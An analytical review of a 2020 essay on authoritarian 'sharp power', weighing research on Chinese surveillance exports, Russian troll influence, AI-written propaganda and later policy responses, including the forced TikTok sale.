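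Carter and Carter found that democracies with working courts, free media and an active civil society were less likely to use Huawei's technology for repression, which is good evidence for what the essay says about legal safeguards. In Zambia, under the elected president Edward Lungu, security forces used Huawei technology and help from Huawei's engineers to intercept journalists' messages and help arrest them. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects, prosecutors raided the presidential offices after the president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data. Several senior officials resigned, and the president disbanded the unit.

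### Do autocracies really buy more?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether autocracies are more likely to receive Chinese technology. Beraja and colleagues found that China's surveillance AI goes disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Carter and Carter found that, after accounting for population, income and Chinese aid, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects.

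The raw figures in Carter and Carter depend heavily on one country. Democracies received about 55% of the money, but Indonesia alone received $391 million. Excluding Indonesia, nearly 70% went to autocracies.

The two teams disagree mainly because they counted different products. A poor country with a large population needs a telephone network whoever governs it, and Huawei's equipment can cost 30% less than its competitors'. Facial recognition has fewer uses, and one of them is identifying protesters. Carter and Carter draw this contrast between their results and the earlier work of Beraja and colleagues.

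The studies also use different benchmarks and measures of instability. Beraja and colleagues ask whether autocracies buy more surveillance AI than their purchases of other advanced technology would suggest, while Carter and Carter ask who gets Huawei projects. Carter and Carter found that coup attempts did not predict Huawei projects, but street cameras do little to stop a coup by a ruler's own generals. So both findings can be true, and autocrats seem unusually keen on Chinese facial recognition but not on Huawei's networks.

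### Africa

African countries have been the usual test case for the idea that China exports its own system. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, concluded that Chinese money had not increased authoritarianism or spread a "Chinese model" of the internet. China had mostly paid for what African governments asked for, and the safe-city projects were chaotic in practice.

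Gagliardone's best example is Ethiopia, which received almost half of all Chinese loans for communications in Africa between 2000 and 2016. If China were exporting a model, it should have shown up there. But the US National Security Agency had trained Ethiopian intelligence officers to tap communications, and the government used software from European companies to spy on opposition leaders and journalists abroad. Gagliardone imagines an Ethiopian spy with American training who uses European software to collect data from a Chinese-built network. The European software comes closest to the essay's own subject, because the Ethiopian government used it to watch people beyond its borders.

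Gagliardone's conclusion is in tension with Carter and Carter's, but the two studies measured slightly different things. A government can filter more websites and monitor more posts without becoming more authoritarian overall or copying China's system. Gagliardone also accepts that Chinese loans strengthen governments at the expense of private companies and civil society, which is worrying where the government is already repressive.

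Surveillance cameras have multiplied since the essay was published. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) carries a statement from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, that 11 African governments have spent at least $2 billion on "smart city" surveillance, mostly from Chinese companies and with Chinese finance. By its count, Nigeria has spent the most, at more than $470 million, followed by Mauritius with $456 million and Kenya with $219 million. The true total is certainly higher, because two of the 11 countries had no figures and the others published incomplete ones.

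The researchers found no compelling evidence that these systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. They also reported that Mozambique had put smart cameras in places where the political opposition is concentrated, and that government critics in Zimbabwe fear facial recognition. These findings are reasons for concern, but they do not show how much repression the cameras have caused. US Africa Command's magazine, ADF, went further, reporting that governments had deployed the systems "primarily to monitor activists and stifle political opposition". The institute was more careful, saying that critics are at high risk.

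China dominates in street cameras, but not in surveillance technology as a whole. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) covered a wider range of technology in Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. Those governments were buying from companies in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel as well as China.

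### Did Russian trolls change anyone's mind?

The essay's account of trolling includes the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimate that the company's posts may have appeared in the Twitter timelines of 32 million Americans in the eight months before the 2016 election.

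That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Eady and colleagues examined the timelines of 1,496 American users, and 1% of them accounted for 70% of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, an average user's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. A few heavily exposed people raised that average, and the typical user had no Russian posts at all. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the trolls mostly reached people who already liked Donald Trump.

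Eady and colleagues compared each person's views in April 2016 with their views just before the election and with how they voted. People who had received more Russian posts did not measurably move towards Trump on the issues, see the candidates as further apart, or change their vote. The best estimate was that the posts lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78.

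The top of that range is larger than Trump's winning margin in Michigan, so we can't rule out from the numbers alone that trolls mattered in a very close state. But the range applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only posts on Twitter, not Facebook or the hacking of political opponents. Eady and colleagues add that a campaign may also succeed indirectly, through the domestic reaction to it.

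Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about Twitter users in a later period in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact*. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October 2017 and again in November, and looked at those who first came into contact with a troll account between the two surveys. Contact made no significant difference on six measures, including hostility to the other party and political ideology. However, only 44 people were in that group, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A comparison over a longer period, with 213 people, also found no effect, but it measured only where they placed themselves between left and right. Neither comparison can establish what effect the troll accounts had on the 2016 election.

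Both studies have the same limitation, which *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* points out in the case of Bail and colleagues. The people who came across the trolls were already unusually partisan, not a random sample. Partisans are hard to persuade, so the results reveal little about how the same posts would have affected undecided people.

These results weaken any claim that Russian trolls swung American opinion, but not the essay's argument about censorship, because trolls can also intimidate people into silence. Someone in Morey's position might well decide never to mention Hong Kong again, and a survey would show no change in his opinions.

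### Propaganda written by AI

Language models have since provided the mechanism missing from the essay's prediction about AI. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) describes the widespread concern that these models would let propagandists mass-produce text at low cost.

*Generative propaganda* (2025) examines a propaganda website with ties to Russia that began using generative AI to produce its articles. After the change, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people read articles from before and after the change, and the AI-assisted ones were still persuasive.

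This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because the propagandists were real and chose the tools themselves. It shows that AI made them more productive without making their work worse. But an article that persuades people who are asked to read it in a survey may persuade nobody on a website that few people visit. The Internet Research Agency had plenty of posts in 2016, but most of them reached a small group of people who already agreed, and writing more articles does not solve that problem.

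## What did the authors want democracies to do, and who took it up?

### Why were democracies unprepared?

Walker and colleagues think democracies caused much of the problem themselves. For three decades after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Western officials and experts saw China mainly as a developing economy. They engaged with it "unconditionally" and expected both sides to gain, while the Communist Party tightened its control at home. Policymakers only recently began to take a broader view, partly because of China's pressure on the NBA, the US basketball league, over Daryl Morey's tweet. Walker and colleagues do not say what conditions the West should have set, or why China would have accepted them.

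Few people in democracies understood how authoritarian governments worked. Officials needed to know how strongly the wish to stay in power drives an autocracy's decisions, and how little independence its private companies may have. Institutions also faced the pressure alone. A single publisher or sports league had little chance against a government that could shut it out of the Chinese market. The authors write that civil society was "picked off one by one". They say China used the same method on countries, courting Central and Eastern European governments separately through a forum called 17+1.

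People had also trusted technology to spread freedom by itself, so they gave too little thought to the rules it would need. Developing countries were especially keen to get connected, and some overlooked the political risks of accepting Chinese equipment. But a poor country may understand those risks and still buy from Huawei because nobody else will build its network at that price. A cheaper alternative would help such a country much more than expert advice.

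### The four goals

Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig want universities, publishers, companies and media organisations to start by recommitting to free expression, which many already promise in their charters. They give no example of an institution that has done this. Cambridge University Press understood academic freedom but still gave in to a threat to its Chinese business in 2017.

Their second goal, unity, deals with that problem better. A publisher that refuses to censor may lose its Chinese business to a rival that complies, but if every publisher refuses, the Chinese authorities have to drop the demand or do without all of them. As an example, the authors cite a 2018 statement in which the Association of University Presses reaffirmed its principles as government pressure grew. They don't report that the statement changed any publisher's decision.

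The third goal is expertise. Every democracy, they argue, should be able to monitor its own dealings with authoritarian states, because a sponsored newspaper supplement or a training trip for journalists looks harmless until someone considers it alongside the state's other activities. In Australia, reporters, think tanks and academics were doing this, and their work contributed to a serious public debate about the Communist Party's influence. Australia is the authors' most convincing example, since bad press seems to have helped restore the news on the ABC's Mandarin service.

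The authors want democracies to deal with technology from authoritarian countries and to hold their own platforms to democratic norms. The outcry over Google's censored search engine fits the second aim. San Francisco's rules on facial recognition serve both aims because they apply to Chinese and American systems alike, but they bind only the city's own agencies. Ecuador is the more relevant case for most buyers of Chinese equipment. Work by local civil society groups there informed the foreign reporting on ECU 911, and the authors suggest that groups elsewhere learn from it.

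The authors attach no law, budget or export control to any of these goals. They ask for "a comprehensive, coherent, and collective vision" and rely heavily on civil society to supply it. Their reason, given in a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article that the National Endowment for Democracy's *How Democracies Can Fight Authoritarian Sharp Power* summarises, is that democracies cannot rely on governments alone, even with new laws against foreign interference such as Australia's. Turning to civil society is sensible where the government is the problem, as it was in Ecuador. It is also a natural answer from people whose employer gives grants to civil society groups. But those groups can't finance a telephone network or stop a company from exporting cameras.

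### More specific proposals from NED

NED published something more concrete within months. Wright (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, recommended that democracies keep certain kinds of data apart.

Phones and other devices produce huge amounts of what Wright calls "broad data", such as where people go and what they click on. Governments hold "ground truth" data, which are reliable records about a person, such as tax returns, medical files and police records. When a government combines the two, surveillance software can use the records as labels to learn which patterns of everyday behaviour go with, say, a criminal record, and then look for those patterns in everyone else. China is trying to combine such data, most brutally in Xinjiang. Wright worries that the World Bank and business consultants are encouraging fragile democracies to do the same without much thought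 about how a later government could use the data.

A legislature could turn this into law, which isn't true of most of the 2020 essay. The drawback is that linked records are also useful for things like controlling epidemics, and Wright wants to keep those benefits. Other parts of the paper are out of date. Wright thought propagandists would still need teams of people to produce effective messages because AI was poor at understanding context, but language models have since taken over much of that work.

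Wright also explains why technical standards matter. In June 2019, an international standard for "smart" street lights proposed by the Chinese companies ZTE and China Mobile was accepted. It includes an option to add video cameras and reportedly matches the design of ZTE's own product. Countries that can't afford to write their own standards often adopt international ones, so the standard can give ZTE an advantage and make street surveillance easier in places that never debated it.

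Hoffman (2021), in *Double-Edged Sword*, is more alarmed about standards than Wright. She cites a US-China Business Council count showing that China's secretariat positions on technical committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rose by 73% between 2011 and 2020. Wright points out that China still held less than 10% of such positions in 2018, and that the European Union, Britain, the United States and Japan held almost all the rest. Both can be right, since China started from a low base. Wright also thinks China's expertise gives it a legitimate role, and warns that pushing back too hard could split the international system.

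Hoffman's paper closed the National Endowment for Democracy's series on sharp power, according to the endowment's *International Forum for Democratic Studies April 2021 Newsletter* (2021). She mainly argues that the same equipment can be used for useful services and political control. A smart electricity meter gives customers accurate bills, but it may also help police notice an unusual gathering. Data collected in one country can also improve surveillance in another. Under a 2018 agreement, Zimbabwe was to send its citizens' biometric data to the Chinese company CloudWalk, which would make the company's software better at recognising faces from different ethnic groups.

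Hoffman wants civil society groups to join the bodies that write standards, and researchers to build a public database of technology supply chains. A property developer or a small business could then check what data a product collects before buying it. This practical suggestion would have helped the authors' case for transparency. She also opposes rules that treat every country alike, as San Francisco's do, because she thinks they hide how a particular government uses technology.

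Neither paper is good evidence that the 2020 essay influenced anyone. Wright cites it in the first endnote to define sharp power, but the argument for separating data does not depend on it. Hoffman takes her definition from Walker and Ludwig's 2017 report and Walker's 2018 essay. NED published both papers, and Wright and Hoffman each thank Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig for their help, so the citation shows a shared vocabulary among people who were already working together.

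### Kalathil in the White House

The essay's ideas could have reached policy more directly through Kalathil's career. Under President Biden she became Coordinator for Democracy and Human Rights at the National Security Council, where she set up a new directorate, according to the USC Annenberg Center on Communication Leadership and Policy. She also oversaw the first Summit for Democracy and the development of the first US Strategy on Countering Corruption, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Shanthi Kalathil*. Neither biography credits the essay with any policy. She had studied the internet and authoritarian rule since at least 2003, so she may have taken the same views into government even if she had not co-written the essay.

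### Walker's later essay and book

Walker returned to the subject in the *Journal of Democracy* in October 2022, where he mainly argued that a handful of democracies had responded well but most societies were "dangerously underequipped" (Walker 2022, *Rising to the Sharp Power Challenge*). A post drawn from the essay names Australia, the Czech Republic, Taiwan and Lithuania as the successes. Walker credits persistent journalists and civil society groups, as well as independent experts on China in the first three countries (Walker 2022, *China's Sharp Power and its Threat to Democracy*).

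The post is more specific about expertise than the 2020 essay. Walker wants "knowledge hubs" in individual countries, where specialists would work with journalists and watchdogs and share what they learn with the public. He also gives much more attention to "elite capture", in which an authoritarian government wins over foreign officials and other influential people. He argues that ordinary transparency rules don't fix this, and that when elite capture succeeds, civil society has to respond because the officials won't.

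He adds one recommendation on technology, that democracies adopt common standards "that embrace transparency and accountability". He considers this urgent because autocracies are "only scratching the surface" of what technology offers them, as quoted in Democracy Digest's *Rising to digital authoritarians’ sharp power challenge*. He does not say what the standards should require or who should write them. Walker repeats the recommendation word for word in *The Persistent Threat of Sharp Power to Democracy*, but concedes there that transparency alone is not enough.

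Hoffman had already described a case that makes common standards look less promising. In 2020 the British Standards Institution confirmed that YITU, a Chinese facial-recognition company, met an international standard for managing personal information. YITU also worked with the police in Xinjiang, and the New York Times found that a database YITU had generated included code for picking out Uyghurs in surveillance video. A company can handle personal information in an approved way and still help a government persecute people. A useful standard would have to restrict what the software can be used for, and governments that want such software would have good reason to vote against it.

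The *Persistent Threat* paper comes from *Defending Democracy in an Age of Sharp Power* (2023), a Journal of Democracy book that Walker edited with William Dobson and Tarek Masoud. The book does not reprint the 2020 essay. Hoffman wrote its chapter on technology, which is in the half about the threat. The four chapters in the other half cover resistance in Europe, Taiwan and Australia, and resistance to Chinese media manipulation. None of the four has technology in its title. The book is described as offering "case studies of successful resistance", but these are easier to find for universities and newspapers than for surveillance equipment.

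*Emerging Global Challenges to Democracy*, the National Endowment for Democracy's paper for the 2023 Summit for Democracy, filled in some of this. It says that AI surveillance had reached at least 97 countries, and it calls for civil society groups to work with journalists, help write rules for AI and learn to use the technology themselves. AI can help a small group monitor corruption or keep ahead of censors, which the 2020 essay barely discusses. The paper links to Hoffman's report but not to the essay, and it uses the phrase "digital authoritarianism" instead of "sharp power".

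### Has the term fallen out of favour?

Walker left the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) in 2025 and became a vice-president at the Center for European Policy Analysis. NED's president, Damon Wilson, said in *Saying “Farewell” to NED Vice-President Christopher Walker* that Walker and colleagues "shifted the international lexicon" and that policy people routinely talk about sharp power. In April 2026, Justin Kempf introduced Walker on Democracy Paradox by saying that the term had "largely fallen out of favor", although he thought the practice had become more common.

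Kempf is probably closer to the truth. Wilson was praising a departing colleague, and the titles of publications from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) suggest that even its staff had moved on from the term "sharp power". NED's *Emerging Technology & Democracy* lists 31 publications from 2019 to March 2025, but only the 2020 essay and Hoffman's 2021 paper have "sharp power" in their titles. The subjects on the list are still much the same as the essay's. Hoffman's phrase "tech-enhanced authoritarianism" has lasted better, and NED's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* still used it in February 2025.

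Walker told Kempf that the threat is "even stronger today". He said that China, Russia and the Gulf states have kept investing in influence abroad, while democracies have not invested enough to compete. News organisations have cut their foreign correspondents, and Beijing and Moscow have denied visas to many of those who remain. Walker's evidence for a stronger threat is mainly the investment. Nye's objection to the earlier figures therefore still applies, because a government can spend a lot on influence and gain little.

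Walker also sees some progress. More countries screen foreign investments, and democracies share information about interference through the G7's rapid response mechanism. Confucius Institutes have become less common in northern Europe, although he understands that they have spread in southern Europe, the Balkans and Latin America. He thinks the 17+1 forum is now down to 14+1.

Kempf asked whether America's trade disputes with its allies were pushing them towards China. Walker said that driving natural allies away would be "deeply inadvisable", which follows from the essay's call for unity. He did not say whether closing USAID, the US foreign aid agency, was a mistake, but he did say that Americans need to see the benefits of investing in non-military influence.

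### TikTok

The American response to TikTok is a good test because the essay had warned about the app's leaked moderation rules, and the United States did eventually act. Suspicion of the app had grown in the meantime. Persuasion's *Defending Democracy in an Age of Sharp Power*, a review of Walker's book, opens with TikTok posts approving of Osama bin Laden's "Letter to America" and describes the platform as operating under the Communist Party's dictates. But users can make such videos popular without Beijing's help.

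In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, gave up control. In December 2025 TikTok signed a deal for a US joint venture involving Oracle and the investment firm MGX (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture*, 2025). China's government approved the deal, according to Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025). ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake, and Americans continued to use the same app.

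A separate law bans TikTok on government devices, with exceptions for police work, national security and security research. Sunil (2026) reports in *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer* that the Trump administration lifted its restrictions on federal devices in August 2026 because the app's ownership had changed. Government lawyers had cleared the move in July. In a post on Techdirt's *bytedance* page, Mike Masnick argues that the ban clearly still applies, because it covers TikTok and any successor app from a company that ByteDance owns. He considers the alarm over TikTok a "moral panic" and says Trump effectively gave control of the app to friends.

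Forcing a sale is much blunter than anything Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig proposed, and threatening to block a foreign app comes close to the imitation of autocrats that Nye and Kalathil had warned against. The sale reduced ByteDance's stake, but the problem with the leaked rules was that users didn't know what the moderators were suppressing, and a new owner can keep that secret too. MGX is also a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, and the essay counts the Gulf states among the authoritarian powers that extend their influence abroad, though MGX may never try to affect what Americans watch. A rule requiring every large platform to publish its moderation instructions, whoever owned it, would have been closer to what the essay asked for.
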